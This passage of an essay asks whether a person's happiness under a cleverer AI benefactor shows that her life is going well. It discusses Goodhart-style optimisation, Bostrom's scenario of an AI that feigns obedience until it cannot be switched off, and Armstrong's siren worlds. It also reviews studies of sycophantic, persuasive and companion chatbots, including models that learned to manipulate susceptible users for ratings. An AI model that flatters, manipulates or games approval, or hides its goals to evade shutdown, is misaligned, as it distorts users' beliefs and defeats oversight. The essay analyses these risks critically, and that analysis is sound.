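Kwa and colleagues also concede that real errors probably aren't independent of the goal. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought the assumption of independence implausible for most purposes. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. For Ruth, the most effective tricks may well be the most harmful, since someone who is blissful whatever happens won't see a doctor about a lump. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a mathematical example in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so pushing the measure up drives the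 goal down to its minimum. In such a case, a life picked at random would be better for Ruth than one chosen to make her happiest.

This threatens the use of happiness as evidence much more than the growing gap in the simplest model does. We trust happiness because of what we have seen in ordinary lives, where people have few options and rarely meet a powerful trick. A search through a million arrangements can reach lives that nobody has ever lived, so halving the figure may be a sound rule for ordinary lives but useless for those.

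A benefactor can therefore search too hard. If the tricks are harmless, Ruth does best when the AI stops after looking at somewhere between 100 and 200 options. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents and calls it "Goldilocks' Law". Unless people specify a goal in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will bring about a catastrophe, but a suitably constrained agent can still improve on the present. The kind of search matters too. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), picking the best of a limited number of an AI's answers avoids the severe form of the problem, even for many heavy-tailed measures. Part of the reason is that a benefactor that looks at a hundred options is unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion trick, whereas one that can design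 options from scratch might build it.

### Smiles, electrodes and sirens

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that wish into a precise goal. He worries about what he calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI achieves the goal as written by a means the programmer never intended. An essay on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives his examples. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. The idea is much older than AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, mentions genies, King Midas, and the humanoids who left Underhill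 sitting with his hands folded.

The grins are a failure on every theory of welfare, because a paralysed face doesn't show that anyone is happy. The electrodes, however, might produce real bliss, and a hedonist who would enter the experience machine should probably admit that the electrodes would make people's lives go very well. So in Ruth's case, a hedonist only has to worry that the happiness she shows differs from the happiness she feels. Everyone else also has to worry that she could feel happy without doing well.

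Giving the AI a different target may not help. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine with enormous power and the goal of satisfying human desires. People's desires are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person's can mean frustrating another's. The machine might therefore achieve its goal more fully by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

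Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, has described a version in which people inspect the result first. An AI shows them detailed plans for the future and carries out whichever one they approve. A malicious AI could design what Armstrong calls a siren world, a future that looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides immense suffering where they would never find it. He adds that if siren worlds are possible, a search for whatever the inspectors like best could find one without any malice. It would be even more likely to find what he calls a marketing world, where nobody has hidden any horrors, but everything serves to impress the inspectors and life may be terrible in other ways.

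Armstrong argues that faking happiness may be easier than being happy, so we can't assume that most futures that look wonderful would be wonderful. He imagines a contest between two superhuman AIs, one with a population of free and happy people and the other with lifelike puppets. Outside observers will score both populations on a scale that the AIs know in advance. The second AI can make its puppets do whatever raises their score, while people who really are happy will want to spend time on other things. This is persuasive for a contest in which only appearance counts. It doesn't establish how common marketing worlds are among the futures that a real AI would consider, and we don't know how common tricks are either.

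Armstrong suggests that instead of looking for the best future, the inspectors could decide what counts as good enough and choose at random among the futures that pass. This works well in the model with harmless tricks. If the AI picks at random among the arrangements with a happiness above 3, about one in eighteen of them contains a trick, and Ruth's expected welfare is about 1.66. It stays at 1.66 even with a million arrangements to choose from, whereas picking the happiest of a million brings it down to 0. However, Ruth gives up the welfare of 3.44 she could have had if there were no tricks.

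### Whether a clever AI would see the absurdity

To some people, this sounds like a story about a stupid machine. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues against the idea that an AI with the goal of making people happy might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The AI in such stories is too clever for anyone to stop, yet it thinks kindness could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a human who proposed the drip, and he sees no reason to call an AI superintelligent for proposing it.

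Loosemore thinks the mistake comes from picturing an AI that can't doubt its own conclusions. Any intelligent system would know that some of its concepts are vague and that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that the dopamine drip is a clear example of such faulty reasoning, because a design error led it to a plan nobody wanted. The AI would go ahead only if it replied that it didn't care. Loosemore considers such a system incoherent, and he expects that one clever enough to notice the contradiction would redesign itself to take more account of context.

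The IEET essay quotes Bostrom's answer that the AI may well understand that this isn't what people meant. But its final goal is to make them happy, so it will care about what they meant "only instrumentally". It might study the programmers' intentions closely to seem obedient until they could no longer switch it off.

Bostrom is right about the logic. A good tax lawyer may know what parliament meant by a badly drafted clause and still use the loophole, because her job is to reduce her client's bill. Telling her what parliament meant doesn't correct any mistake. Similarly, an AI that doubts its own reasoning has grounds to check whether the drip would make people happy, but those doubts don't change its goal. Loosemore would be right to call the AI incoherent only if its goal were to do what the programmers meant.

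But Bostrom's answer shows only that understanding needn't motivate an AI, and programmers could try to build one in which it does. Loosemore discusses "checking code", which would compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replies that an AI that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anybody. The reply is fair, provided the rule about asking takes priority over all the AI's other goals. But then the rule is what protects people, and an equally clever AI without it would be as dangerous as before.

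Checking also works best against plans that sound absurd, such as a drip, which anyone would object to. But suppose the AI notices that Ruth enjoys her evenings slightly more with people who never disagree with her, and over several years it introduces her to more and more of them. The programmers would probably approve each introduction if the AI asked them, because none would sound absurd. Ruth might end up cheerful but not have heard an honest opinion in years.

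### A benefactor that aims at welfare

None of this is a reason to object to a benefactor that we know is aiming at welfare itself, because a cleverer search would then make Ruth better off. If the AI could see V and picked the highest of 1,000, Ruth's welfare would average 3.24. Her happiness would also average 3.24, because the AI would have ignored the errors and they would cancel out. A happiness of 3.24 therefore suggests a welfare of about 3.24 if the AI chose by welfare from 1,000 options, but only about 1.62 if it chose by happiness.

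A real benefactor has to estimate welfare from signs, so it will often overrate the arrangement it likes best. But a benefactor that cares about Ruth's welfare has a reason to allow for this. It will also reject any trick it recognises, while one that cares only about her happiness will keep the trick because it makes her happy. If a benefactor cares about her welfare, being clever should make it better at spotting tricks.

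It is hard to tell which kind of benefactor we have. Either might tell Ruth that it wants what is best for her. Her happiness can't show which one she has, since she would probably be even happier with the benefactor that doesn't care about her welfare. The problem can also arise without an agent that understands her. A company that tries out a thousand versions of an app and keeps the one with the best ratings is running the same kind of search, and so are developers who train AI systems on users' approval.

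A second sign of welfare would help if the AI took no account of it. Suppose Ruth's sister visits once a year and judges how Ruth is doing, and her errors are independent of the ones that make Ruth seem happy. The sister's estimate will equal Ruth's true welfare on average, however hard the AI searches for happiness. If the AI has picked the happiest of a million arrangements and there are no tricks, Ruth will seem to be at 6.88 and her sister will put her at about 3.44. If there are harmless tricks, Ruth will seem even happier and her sister will put her at about 0. A single visit could easily mislead, but if a hundred people in the AI's care each had such a sister, the average of their estimates would be strong evidence.

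Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures into one that is harder to fool. This makes the errors smaller, but if the AI then aims at the combined measure, it has a reason to impress the sister too. It might arrange for Ruth to be at her best during the week of the visit each year. It could also learn what makes the sister think well of a life and provide that, whether or not it does Ruth any good. Asking Ruth more questions would help even less, because a drug that makes her content with everything would improve all her answers.

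When someone is happy in the care of a much cleverer benefactor, we need to ask whether we can check her welfare by some measure the benefactor is not optimising.

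## What studies of AI systems that please people have found

Researchers can make checks like the sister's on AI systems people already use, because they can question users and come back months later. These systems resemble the AI in the puzzle in some respects, since developers train them partly on what users approve of and many people turn to them for comfort. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Some systems are also better than expert humans at changing a stranger's mind in writing, but that skill is much narrower than arranging a woman's work, friendships and evenings and foreseeing how she will feel about them in ten years.

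### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which it was. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved their ratings than a chat about a neutral topic did.

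| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. In the coaching sessions they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but any gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human was, and none of the 318 estimates was reliably higher than the AI average.

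The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and whether they were true made little difference. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

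The AI that told Ines about her job offer could predict how she would feel after each of 1,956 messages and pick the most pleasing one. The systems in these experiments instead won by saying more than anyone else could. That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, so the experiments don't show how well it could have done by studying each listener. And a listener who can't tell true claims from false ones has little protection against a system that chooses claims without regard for the truth.

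The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm with seven years' experience of raising money for the charity gave 7 pence more than the neutral group. Participants also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

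Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One short conversation with a stranger has little lasting effect, but an AI companion can talk to someone every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would then add up.

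### Flattery

A system can also please people by telling them they were already right. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but after the release users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

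It is encouraging that the public noticed the flattery, but they noticed because it was absurd, and a milder flatterer might have kept its good ratings. ChatGPT had already been flattering people before the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and found that on average they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone asked whether it was wrong to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

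That question came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels and conduct. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Some of this may not be flattery, because an adviser whose standards differed from the forum's would also have sided with some of these writers. The 49% figure is better evidence of flattery, since it doesn't depend only on posts with unfavourable verdicts.

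Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in a 2025 preprint, to see how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with an AI over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had told one version of this AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

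| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | First imagined quarrel experiment | Second imagined quarrel experiment | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (seven-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right (seven-point scale) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People liked the flattering AI better. In the experiment with real quarrels, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Some called it "objective" or "fair", though it was following instructions to agree with them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their judgement just as much whoever they thought had written it. So telling people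 that they are talking to a machine isn't enough to prevent the effect. Telling them that the reply was designed to take their side might have done so, but the researchers didn't tell them that.

These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. This is an important weakness, because some of the difference may come from a harsh AI making people feel guiltier than they otherwise would. In the imagined quarrels, that guilt was arguably deserved, because the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong. But the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous real quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The third experiment does show that an AI can improve or worsen people's view of their own conduct in eight messages, and that people prefer the AI that improves it.

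A hedonist might say that the flattered participants were better off that afternoon, but whether they were better off overall depends on what happened next. If a man who feels better about a quarrel never rings his brother again, even a hedonist should weigh the lost years of company against the pleasant chat. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to make up, but did not check whether they later did.

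### Comfort and attachment

The case for doing people good is stronger for companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports six studies of them. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing didn't. In another, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. The relief seems to have come mainly from feeling heard. People also underestimated how much the companion would help them, whereas people misled by advertising would be expected to overestimate it.

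*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites another study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. That study favoured the humans somewhat, since the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. An AI companion may well be better than being alone and worse than a new acquaintance, so someone deciding whether to use one needs to know which she would otherwise have.

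A user who thinks her AI companion cares about her day may be in the same position as the second widower. A user who knows it is a program is more like the puppet's contented owner, and she really does become less lonely.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), collecting more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Everyone used a chatbot,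 so the trial also can't show how they would have fared without one.

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when designers make an AI friendlier, which is closer to the worry about benefactors. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmest ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

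The trial was designed to separate liking from wanting. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, their drive to seek it out, because one sometimes occurs without the other. Heavy gamblers, for example, may crave the next bet long after betting has stopped being fun. If warm AI systems had a similar effect, people's eagerness to return to them would be poor evidence of enjoyment, and even a hedonist would have to stop relying on that eagerness.

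Participants at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people getting used to the colder versions and liking them more. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by only 0.17 points per session, or a little over 3 points in all, so the novelty wore off without people coming to dislike them. Participants didn't find the warmer versions more helpful, as the difference was 0.2 points, well within chance.

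Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the AI. Each week, they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and users of the warmer versions averaged 6 points sadder than users of the colder ones. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and also changed faster with warmer versions. Warm AI also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues detected no benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

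Liking and wanting therefore diverged, but only slightly. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, and people can be sad to lose something that was good for them. The result is more worrying because people grew sadder to leave while feeling less understood, and their lives had not measurably improved. That is a reason to doubt that attachment to an AI shows it is doing someone good, though it isn't evidence that the AI did them harm.

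Two other findings bear on how clever these systems are at pleasing people. Participants preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest ones, so a designer who made the AI as warm as possible would have pleased them less. Giving the AI access to a user's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful the user found it. The AI apparently pleased people in much the same way with or without their earlier conversations, whereas a benefactor much cleverer than the user would draw on everything it knew about her.

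### Conversations that users liked and sometimes regretted

Experiments control what an AI does, so they can't show how often it does such things in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain were working at the time. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude itself classify the conversations, and checked a sample of its ratings against human ones.

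The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. An AI that told a user her family was spying on her might distort her beliefs. One that declared her boyfriend toxic might replace her judgement of him with its own, and one that wrote all her messages to him might lead her to say things she didn't mean.

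This definition is narrower than the complaint about the whispering earring. Someone who asked Claude about every decision and always obeyed wouldn't count as disempowered if her beliefs were accurate and the advice suited her values. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor the loss of a skill has to be a problem, as when people who have satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. Their definition also relies on the user having values of her own to compare with her actions, so it would be hard to apply to Nadia after a benefactor had taught her to love the boatyard.

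A single conversation rarely reveals what someone believes or values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when the subject was personal, making up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

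In the conversations that threatened to distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented falsehoods. Far more often, it confirmed what users already suspected, and they built further beliefs on its agreement. Users had asked for that agreement, and they usually asked for the moral verdicts and the scripts too. Claude therefore seems less like Underhill's humanoids, which impose their help, and more like a servant who keeps giving people what they ask for. Being asked doesn't excuse it if the user is already vulnerable, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, for instance because of a crisis or a bereavement.

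Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations, using a separate collection of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. But if users found this behaviour unpleasant, they ought to have rated these conversations lower.

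Nobody asked the same users to rate the conversations again later. The closest evidence of what they thought later comes from conversations in which the user returned to say what had happened. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such regret got markedly fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, got more than average, and most of those users continued to hold the belief.

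Approval therefore failed to reveal the problem when users were most mistaken. A user who regrets sending a text message can learn from her boyfriend's angry reply that something went wrong, but one who now falsely believes that her colleagues are plotting against her will take their puzzled denials as further proof. These cases are rare in the data, at about one conversation in 2,000 for false beliefs and one in 5,500 for regretted actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the adviser.

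If users approve of such conversations, training on approval could make them more common. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would have hidden the problem.

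Later evidence from a real training tool is milder. Developers often score a system's answers during training with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the highest-scoring answer. This is the selection procedure from the model of Ruth's life, with 32 options instead of a million. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random, so training with this preference model would probably do little to encourage or discourage such answers.

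The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in them. The models also got better at ordinary tasks, so users may have had fewer failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

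### What the developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that cover these problems. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to. Claude may let people rely on it if they would endorse this on reflection, as someone who asks for code might if they don't want to learn programming. But when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also care whether they have other people to turn to. Anthropic forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

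In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the rules for its models, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them. It also tells them not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In a section added that month, OpenAI asks models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

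OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules call for similar behaviour, but Anthropic's rely more on what the user would endorse on reflection. That standard is sensible for a system whose users spend most of their day among other people who can help them judge it, but it would be weak for a benefactor that had shaped what its users endorse. OpenAI's warning against isolation is easier to check in a transcript, and it also protects the outside opinions that make a user's endorsement meaningful.

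A written rule against sycophancy doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included such a rule in February 2025, two months before the company released the update it had to withdraw. Cheng and colleagues tested their eleven models, including some from both companies, between March and August of that year. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic of them endorsed users far more often than people did. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and found that the score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

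All of this evidence predates Anthropic's constitution, as do the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. It shows that there was plenty for its rules to correct, but not whether they have worked. Outsiders will find that difficult to check because the companies hold the transcripts. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they used to classify conversations, so another company could run the same test on its own assistant and publish the result. An auditor with access to several companies' data would be better, since each company has an interest in reporting a low figure.

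### Approval and lasting welfare

The evidence that flattery wins momentary approval is fairly strong. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to flattery at random, so the flattery caused the higher ratings, and Anthropic's data from ordinary use are consistent with this. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's short-term preferences, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that these preferences overstate how much people will go on liking a system that courts them. Even a company that wanted only to keep its customers happy for a year would therefore have a reason to stop relying on first impressions.

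The evidence about lasting welfare is much thinner. Nobody in these studies measured anything for longer than about a month, except for the opinions and donations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up. Sharma and colleagues mention a second randomised trial, by Lennart Luettgau and others, which also found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, although people readily followed the AI's personal advice. These two null results don't prove that there is no benefit. The participants in Kirk's main trial were a cross-section of British adults, most of whom may not have been lonely enough for ten minutes of conversation to help. A chatbot could greatly help a few isolated people, such as housebound widows, without changing the average noticeably.

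Researchers have also measured only some of what might matter. A hedonist would want to know how people felt over several years, including when they weren't talking to an AI. An objective list theorist would want to know whether they kept their friends and got things done. Willingness to apologise is some evidence about whether people keep their friends, but feeling understood by a chatbot isn't evidence of either outcome. Until someone follows users for long enough to find out, developers can't cite high ratings as proof that their products are good for people.

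We can learn even less from these studies about superhuman systems. They make it harder to believe that people would always notice and resent a benefactor that was influencing them, because participants enjoyed talking to the AI that outargued the experts and described the flattering AI as objective. But present systems persuade through the volume of what they say, and knowing about their users did not help the friendly ones tested so far, so we can't infer from them what a system that completely understood each person could do.

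Present systems also become tiresome, a fault that protects people. Kirk's participants got used to the jokes and the show of interest within a month, and found the AI less engaging as a result. A superhuman AI would predict this boredom. It could be warm one day and brisk the next, pick an occasional small quarrel, or stay away for a week so that its user missed it. She might keep enjoying its company for the rest of her life, and researchers who interviewed her would find no decline in her enjoyment.
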